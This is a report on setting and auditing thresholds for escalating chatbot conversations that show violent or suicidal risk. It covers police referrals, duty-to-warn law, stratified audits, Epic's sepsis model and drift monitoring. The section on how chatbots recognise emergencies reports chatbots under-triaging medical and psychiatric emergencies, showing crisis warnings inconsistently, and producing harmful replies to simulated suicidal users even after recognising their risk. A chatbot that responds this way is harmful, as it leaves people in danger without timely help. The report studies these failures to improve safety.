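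In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million weekly users. At the invented company's 15 minutes a case, reading one conversation from each would take 37,500 hours, which would require about 1,250 employees each spending 30 hours a week on cases. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users. A small team can therefore read only a fraction of these conversations, so the threshold for human review has to be far above "explicit signs".

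OpenAI publishes much better figures on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline between January and June 2026, about 700 a day, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The page has no equivalent count of violence flags or reviews. The rates of 700 CyberTipline reports and two violence referrals a day can't be used to compare how common child abuse and planned violence are, because the law requires only the child abuse reports and, as OpenAI notes, several reports can concern the same user. Violence referrals also have no clearinghouse like NCMEC to catch the company's mistakes.

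OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on violence prevention. It hasn't committed to specific metrics. The most useful data would be the number of cases at each step and the time between steps, broken down by country. Comparable figures from Anthropic and other companies that refer users to police would show whether OpenAI's two referrals a day is unusually high or low.

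### The case for a lower bar

Supporters of more referrals point to the deaths a referral might prevent. After Tumbler Ridge, Eby said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. When the possible harm is this severe, even a small probability of it can justify action.

Suppose referring a would-be school shooter to police would prevent the attack one time in five, and people consider a shooting as bad as 10,000 mistaken police visits. Referring a real attacker would then have an expected benefit equal to avoiding 2,000 mistaken visits, so a referral is justified when the probability that the user is a real attacker exceeds 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. By this standard, a company that required strong evidence of imminent planning would be far too cautious about making referrals.

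But at that threshold, police would check about 2,000 borderline users for each one who was planning an attack, and about 10,000 for each attack they prevented. Those checks would take officers away from other emergencies, which the calculation leaves out unless the harm counted for a mistaken visit includes the shadow price of police time. The calculation also assumes that officers would handle the ten-thousandth referral as well as the first. If they stopped taking ChatGPT referrals seriously, they would prevent a smaller share of attacks, and the threshold should rise.

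Giansante argues for a lower bar on different grounds. When companies set their own thresholds and suffer no consequences for a mistake, she writes, their incentives favour doing nothing. Burglar-alarm owners and social-media platforms had more to fear from a miss, and their incentives favoured acting. Before Tumbler Ridge, a chatbot company that stayed silent risked little, while one that reported users risked its reputation for privacy. Lawsuits and public anger have since made silence riskier, so companies could now report too readily.

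### The case for a higher bar

People write "I could kill him" every day without meaning it, and an automated system can't always tell such remarks from a plan. Each mistaken referral gives the police a private conversation. It can also lead to a frightening visit, an arrest or forced hospital care. In Emanuel and colleagues' study, forced hospital care raised the risk of death for patients when doctors disagreed about whether to hospitalize them.

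People who fear being reported may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose 100 users are planning violence and the company refers 60 of them. A looser rule would refer 70% of those who still confide in the chatbot. If 15 of the 100 stopped doing so, the company would refer 70% of 85, which is still about 60, and would raise more false alarms. The result could be worse if some of those 15 would have calmed down after talking to the chatbot. Huxiu reports that researchers worry about this self-censorship but gives no measurement of it. Publicity around the Florida arrest may have increased it.

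Privacy also matters to people who have nothing to hide from the police. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* notes that child safety has been used before to weaken privacy protections. A government could later use a company's system for detecting murder threats to find protesters or women seeking abortions. Raising the referral threshold would do little to prevent this, because the risk depends more on how much the company scans and stores. Short storage times and a published list of reasons for referral would protect users better.

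The company's choice would be easier if it had an option between banning a user and calling the police. Canadian officials and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. Such a panel could include people who know local services and could ask a school counsellor or a mobile crisis team to contact the user. But it would need staff and would give more strangers access to private messages, so it would suit only cases that reviewers already consider serious.

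OpenAI has chosen an automatic measure for some of these cases. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account if this happened several times. Ending the conversation takes no reviewer time and stops the chatbot from encouraging the user. It also prevents the conversation from producing more evidence, so the conversation should go to a reviewer if its score is anywhere near the threshold.

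### The therapist's duty to warn

Therapists have faced the same choice since the 1970s. A psychotherapist at the University of California, Berkeley, learned that a patient planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the police but not Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who has reasonable grounds to believe that a patient may seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, and that confidentiality alone does not excuse failing to do so. This duty to warn, or duty to protect, later spread to other professions and other parts of the United States.

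OpenAI's policy resembles this rule because it treats danger to others as a reason to break confidentiality. But telling the police was not enough to protect Tarasoff. A chatbot company that applied her case strictly would also ask whether the intended victim knows about the threat. The Florida man told ChatGPT in some conversations that his former girlfriend did not know of his threats. OpenAI could hardly have phoned her, because a company seldom knows the intended victim's identity and a call from a stranger at a technology company might do harm. A company can instead ask the police to warn the victim, and include in the referral everything the user wrote about who the victim is.

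The comparison breaks down in other ways:

- A therapist has met the patient, can ask questions and usually knows their history. A reviewer has a text and perhaps 15 minutes.
- A therapist may have a few dozen patients, and hears a threat because one of them makes it. A chatbot company searches the messages of hundreds of millions of people, so even a very good detector will produce many false alarms.
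- The therapist's duty begins with what the therapist believes. If a company's duty began only when an employee read a message, the company could avoid it by employing fewer reviewers.

A duty for chatbot companies would therefore have to cover how they look for threats, how quickly they review them, and what they do when they believe one is real. Huxiu notes that no court decision comparable to the Tarasoff case has yet settled what AI companies owe to users or to the people users threaten.

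### What the law requires

US federal law allows companies to report but doesn't require them to. The Stored Communications Act lets a platform disclose a user's data to prevent an emergency involving death or serious injury. According to a University of Minnesota analysis cited by Huxiu, the act requires no particular safety response. Companies therefore write their own standards, and no independent body checks them.

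State laws on suicide require a little more. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal content that includes referring the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referral notices they issued. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025. Neither law requires a company to alert police or family. A count of notices has the same weakness as OpenAI's 200 referrals, because it doesn't show how many users in danger never saw a notice or how many contacted the crisis service.

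Prosecutors may address these questions before legislators do. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT bore responsibility for a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* describes a subpoena for all of OpenAI's policies and training materials since March 2024 on threats to others, threats to self and the reporting of crimes, with the dates of any changes. A company will struggle to answer such a demand if it can't explain why it chose its threshold or when it changed it.

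Canada has no clear legal framework for what an AI company must do after detecting dangerous behaviour. Giansante wants AI companies to have an enforceable duty to report it, like banks, which must flag transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients.

A law that penalised companies only for missing threats would probably repeat the problems of child-abuse reporting, where platforms send doubtful tips to protect themselves and police can't sort them. Legislators could instead require companies to review high-scoring threats within a fixed time, record the reasons for each decision and include enough detail in referrals for police to act. A regulator could then penalise companies for ignoring cases or sending useless referrals, without expecting them to predict every attack.

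## Testing the threshold and watching it in use

A regulator judging a company's threshold would want to know how many emergencies the system misses. The company usually doesn't know, because it learns whether a conversation was an emergency only if the detector escalates it. At the chatbot company's threshold of 2.84, about 25 emergencies a day are among the some 99,700 conversations that nobody opens.

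A fault in the detector can therefore make the service look better. Suppose a software update stops the detector from reading a language that accounts for a tenth of both conversations and emergencies. Alerts fall from 300 a day to 270, the mean wait drops from 10 minutes to about 5, and precision stays at 25%. The manager sees a faster service, but the detector now misses seven or eight more people a day.

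Retraining can make this worse. If engineers label every unescalated conversation as harmless, they train the next detector to ignore the emergencies that the present one misses. Systems that learn while running can have the same problem. Saketos and colleagues warn that a system that overestimates its language model may stop consulting the experts whose answers would correct the overestimate.

### Auditing conversations below the threshold

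Reviewers can find cases the detector missed by reading some of the conversations it did not escalate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes sampling as the only practical way for a platform to estimate what its moderation system misses, and adds that rarer misses require larger samples.

Emergencies are so rare here that the company would learn very little from a plain random sample. A sample of 1,000 unescalated conversations would contain an average of 0.25 emergencies, and 78% of such samples would contain none. If reviewers found one, the company would estimate that it missed 100 people a day, four times the true number. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes a similar problem with rare false positives. Even when a random sample should contain one false positive on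 average, it has about a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of giving an estimate at least twice the true figure.

About three-quarters of the missed emergencies score 2.0 or more, but only 2% of unescalated conversations score that high, so an audit can find more of the missed emergencies by concentrating on these high-scoring conversations. The table shows a month's audit of 1,000 conversations that does this.

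| Score | Conversations a day | Missed emergencies a day | Read in a month | Emergencies reviewers would find | Missed emergencies a day that each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 2.84 | 405 | 9.6 | 300 | 7 | 1.35 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 1,662 | 9.2 | 500 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Below 2.0 | 97,633 | 6.7 | 200 | almost always 0 | 488 |

The weights in the last column correct for the uneven sampling. Each weight is the number of conversations a day in the band divided by the number that reviewers read. If reviewers find seven emergencies in the top band and three in the middle one, the estimate is 7 × 1.35 + 3 × 3.3, or about 19 missed emergencies a day. Chance would typically move this estimate by about 7 in either direction. Without the weights, finding ten emergencies in 1,000 conversations would lead to an estimate of almost 1,000 missed emergencies a day.

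*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured the benefit of this method on a detector that picked out paragraphs about wages. Sampling equally from ten score bands and weighting the results gave estimates of sensitivity with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for plain random sampling. Pinterest uses a related method, taking daily samples that favour risky and widely viewed content and labelling them with a language model (Manickavasagam, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A chatbot company should be wary of using a language model for the labelling, because it may miss the same emergencies as the detector.

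The estimate is still unreliable in the lowest band, where a single find, or a single mistaken label, would add 488 to it. A second reviewer should therefore confirm every find there, and the company should report that band separately. Even if reviewers read 2,400 of these conversations over a year and found nothing, the company could still be missing up to about 120 people a day in that band. It also needs other ways to find people the detector misses, such as a second detector of a different kind, complaints from families, and reports from crisis lines. Counting alerts by language would have revealed the faulty update at once.

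At 15 minutes a conversation, the audit takes 250 hours a month, the work of about two employees. Taking that time from the alert queue would miss more emergencies than the audit finds. Reviewers would open 33 fewer alerts a day and miss one or two more emergencies as a result, while the audit would find about ten a month. The auditors should read each conversation on the day it happens, so that they can help anyone they find in danger.

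### From past data to live use

Before applying a threshold to all users, the company can test it on past conversations, run it on live ones without acting on the results, release it to some users, and then compare what happens to people with and without it.

Testing thresholds on past data shows roughly how many alerts each would produce. But if the company's only labels come from conversations that the old detector escalated, the test will understate how well a new detector performs. Suppose the new detector catches 20 of the 25 emergencies that the old one misses. Nobody has labelled those conversations as emergencies, so the test counts them as 20 extra false alarms. The test set therefore needs audited conversations from below the old threshold, and they should be more recent than the training data.

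In a silent run, the new detector scores live conversations but sends no alerts. The company learns how many alerts would arrive each hour, including in the evening rush. If an old detector is still sending alerts, reviewers can read only the conversations on which the two disagree. If there is no old detector, about 1,000 people whom the new one correctly flags would get no help during a two-week silent run. The company could learn almost as much by scoring last month's conversations and keeping the silent run to a day or two.

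A release to a tenth of users would send reviewers about 30 alerts a day, seven or eight of them real. That is enough to reveal confusing screens, wrong phone numbers and cases that nobody knows how to handle. It would reveal almost nothing about queues or alarm fatigue, which appear only when reviewers are busy, so the company should expand the release in steps and check waiting times at each one.

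The last comparison is the hardest. Suppose 1% of people in danger die within a month and human review prevents a fifth of those deaths. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 35,000 emergencies with review and 35,000 without, which is almost two years of all emergencies on the platform. A company could not ethically withhold review for that long. It can instead measure a more common outcome, such as whether people reached a crisis service within a day, and it can randomly choose which borderline conversations to review when it can't review them all. It could also switch the system on one region at a time, as Kaiser Permanente did with its hospitals, but in random order.

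Skipping this stage is risky even when detection works well, because the response may do harm, as the online skills training for suicidal outpatients appeared to do.

### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had properly tested it.

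*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all stays. Those figures imply that 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

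The alerts were even less useful than their precision suggests, because doctors had often already recognised the sepsis. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. A chatbot company should decide what counts as an emergency before the test. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later comparison of hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

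In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can adjust to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of the cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
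|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version was better at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old one's precision was only 7% to 14%. But Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or flood its nurses with alerts. The last row, calculated from the study's figures, gives a sensitivity considerably lower than the headline figure. Precision is 13% to 26% when each visit counts once, but 3% to 5% when every score counts and the sepsis has to begin within 12 hours.

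Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care, so the old version ran silently while the new one sent alerts. This risks circularity, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the launch, so a large effect on the count is unlikely, but the count still leaves out patients with untreated sepsis. The study also didn't measure whether the model saved lives.

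Three rival systems (COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch) have generally had better reported discrimination than Epic's second version, which beats simple bedside scores. These results come from different hospitals, so they don't show which system a given hospital should buy. In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using Epic's first version.

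### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

A chatbot company may use a language model as its detector or rely on the chatbot itself to tell people to seek help. Independent tests in 2026 produced very different results, partly because the testers asked their questions in different ways.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. Those 64 responses came from only four case descriptions, covering an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The feature made no such error in 128 further responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke.

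Its suicide warnings were harder to excuse. A banner with crisis-line details appeared for only 4 of 14 case descriptions. One case was a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner always appeared when he described only his symptoms, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger he was in.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompts, which required a single-letter answer. The rate was 50% when the models replied in ordinary prose to messages written as a patient might write them, and 21% when they had to answer the same messages with a letter. All of the under-triaged prose answers recommended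 same-day care, which counted as too late. A company that tests its detector in one format and runs it in another may therefore learn little about live performance.

The under-triage rate was lower for psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of them (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Over-triage made up 97% of all errors. The chatbots' stated confidence was useless for setting a threshold, because 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for every missed emergency. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, under-triage ranged from 10% of ChatGPT's answers to 22% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

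Weilnhammer and colleagues put every relevant fact into one message, typically of more than 500 words, but few people in distress write like that. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) presented five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse either in one message or scattered through an everyday conversation of 21 turns. Support workers had decided in advance what a good reply would be.

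| Models | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26% to 59% | 3% to 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68% to 97% | 59% to 87% |

These figures suggest that a detector that scores each message separately will give low scores to people who reveal their distress gradually. Those people would fall into the lowest band of the audit, where reviewers are least likely to find them. The figures aren't rates of missed emergencies, because none of the five signs amounted to a crisis on its own.

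Recognising danger also doesn't guarantee a safe reply. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, simulated 960 conversations with suicidal users. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. For three Character.AI personas, the rate of full recognition fell from 62–88% when users had suicidal thoughts to 17–28% when they had a plan. A language model judged the replies, and the team warns that this judge may have reacted more strongly to explicit messages about planning.

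All of these tests used invented people. According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), nobody has yet shown that any such evaluation of general-purpose chatbots predicts safety or outcomes for high-risk users in real life. The tests are good for finding failures before release, but a system that scores well still needs an audit.

### What to track once the system is live

No single measure is enough, because several different problems can push it in the same direction.

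| Measure | Usual value for the chatbot | What a change may signal |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per eight-hour shift | 100 | A rise can follow a news event or a faulty update. A fall may mean that emergencies are scoring lower. |
| Alerts waiting over 30 minutes | 10% | A rise means too few reviewers, longer cases or more sudden bursts. |
| Precision | 25% | A fall can come from more false alarms, fewer emergencies or stricter reviewers. |
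| Time per case | 15 minutes | A fall may mean hurried reading. A rise may mean harder cases or tired staff. |
| Missed emergencies found by audit | about 19 a day with scores of 2.0 or more | A rise means that the detector is missing more people or that emergencies are more common. |
| All of these by language, age group and hour | similar across groups | A gap may mean that the detector or the reviewers serve one group badly. |

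Some variation in alert counts and precision is due to chance. A shift that averages 100 alerts will usually have between 80 and 120, and weekly precision will usually stay between 23% and 27%. A manager who adjusted the threshold after every unusual shift would mostly be reacting to noise.

Reading the measures together narrows down the cause. The next table shows what would happen if the threshold stayed at 2.84 while something else changed.

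| Change | Alerts a day | Precision | Missed emergencies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 25% | 25 |
| Emergencies double | 374 | 40% | 51 |
| Ordinary scores spread out (standard deviation 1.1) | 565 | 13% | 25 |
| Emergencies score lower (mean 3.0) | 282 | 20% | 44 |
| An update lowers every score by 0.2 | 186 | 36% | 32 |

A manager who watched only workload and precision would be pleased with the faulty update in the last row. When ordinary scores spread out, both figures look terrible. The detector still misses no more people than before, but those it flags would wait far longer.

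The company can mix past conversations with known answers into the queue to find out whether faster reviewers are hurrying or have become more skilled, which time per case can't show. With 200 planted emergencies, it could usually measure a 95% response rate to within about 3 percentage points. That would be precise enough to tell whether reviewers had fallen below 87%, the response rate at which opening 530 alerts a day stops being worthwhile. The tests would take 50 hours of reviewers' time, so quiet shifts suit them best.

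A detector should be checked separately in each language, because a good average can hide failure in one of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites research in which users of languages with little training data were about three times as likely to get harmful content from a model, even without trying to. Sensitivity alone can also mislead. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), several models caught almost everyone in danger by flagging all or nearly all calls as at risk, but they classified only about half of the calls correctly. Translating the calls into English preserved performance in that study, and a company could test translation on its own conversations.

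### Drift in the cases and in the reviewers

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong even if no one changes it. Users may adopt new slang, the company may enter another country, or a television series about suicide may make ordinary conversations look more alarming. Engineers call such gradual change drift. Audits and regular calibration checks can detect drift in the conversations, as long as the people who label them keep the same standards.

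If precision falls from 25% to 20%, the detector may have become worse, or reviewers may have stopped counting vague threats as emergencies. Having reviewers label the same set of conversations at intervals can help show which happened. If they marked 80 of 100 reference conversations as emergencies in January and only 65 in June, their standard has changed. Pinterest keeps a reference set like this, labeled by specialists, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026).

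Reviewers' accuracy can also change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple images fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of a session, although all nine had passed the usual attention checks.

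Their method gives the system a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, and the system sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. Unlike FALCON, the method doesn't assume that tiredness follows a particular curve. With simulated experts based on three real image labellers, it raised the combined accuracy of human and machine by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a system that ignored time. Replaying the labellers' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

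Most of the improvement came from learning when accuracy usually falls. Feedback on recent answers added at most 0.4 points when the expert followed the usual pattern, but it mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The chatbot company could therefore get much of the benefit from a better rota if planted cases showed that its reviewers made more mistakes at certain hours.

The method has the same limitation as the detector, because it can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use the records of reviewers' accuracy to monitor individual workers. Reviewers who feared that would have a reason to pass doubtful cases to the police instead of risking a mistake,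 so the company should use the records only to plan shifts and assign cases.

### When to reset the threshold, and who approves it

The company should review the threshold on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, and whenever it changes the detector, the number of reviewers or the service that takes confirmed emergencies. It should review it early if precision stays outside its usual range for two weeks, if more than 10% of alerts regularly wait over half an hour, or if two audits in a row find more missed emergencies than expected.

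Changing the threshold fixes only some of the problems a review may find. If an update has lowered every score by 0.2, moving the threshold from 2.84 to 2.64 restores the old balance exactly. If emergencies have doubled, the company needs more reviewers, and if the detector can't process a language, no threshold will help. Small adjustments are seldom worth making. Lowering the threshold from 2.84 to 2.80 would add about 30 alerts a day to catch one more emergency, and the extra waiting could easily cancel the gain.

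Engineers can propose a change to the threshold, but neither they nor the manager who pays the reviewers should approve it alone. The panel of users and reviewers that sets the cost ratio should confirm that the new threshold still reflects it. The head of the review team should confirm that there are enough staff, and one named senior person with clinical experience should sign the decision. The published steps for a rush are the only changes that need no new approval.

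A company should require stronger evidence to raise the threshold than to lower it. If it lowers the threshold too far, the queue grows within hours and everyone notices, but if it raises the threshold too far, alerts become fewer and more accurate, and the people it now misses appear only in the audit. A company should therefore never raise its threshold and cut its audit at the same time.

Each change needs a dated record of the reason, the approvers and the expected effect on alerts, precision and missed emergencies. A month later, someone can compare the expected effect with what happened and reverse the change if it was wrong. The company should avoid changing the detector, the threshold and the rota in the same week, or it won't know which change caused the result.
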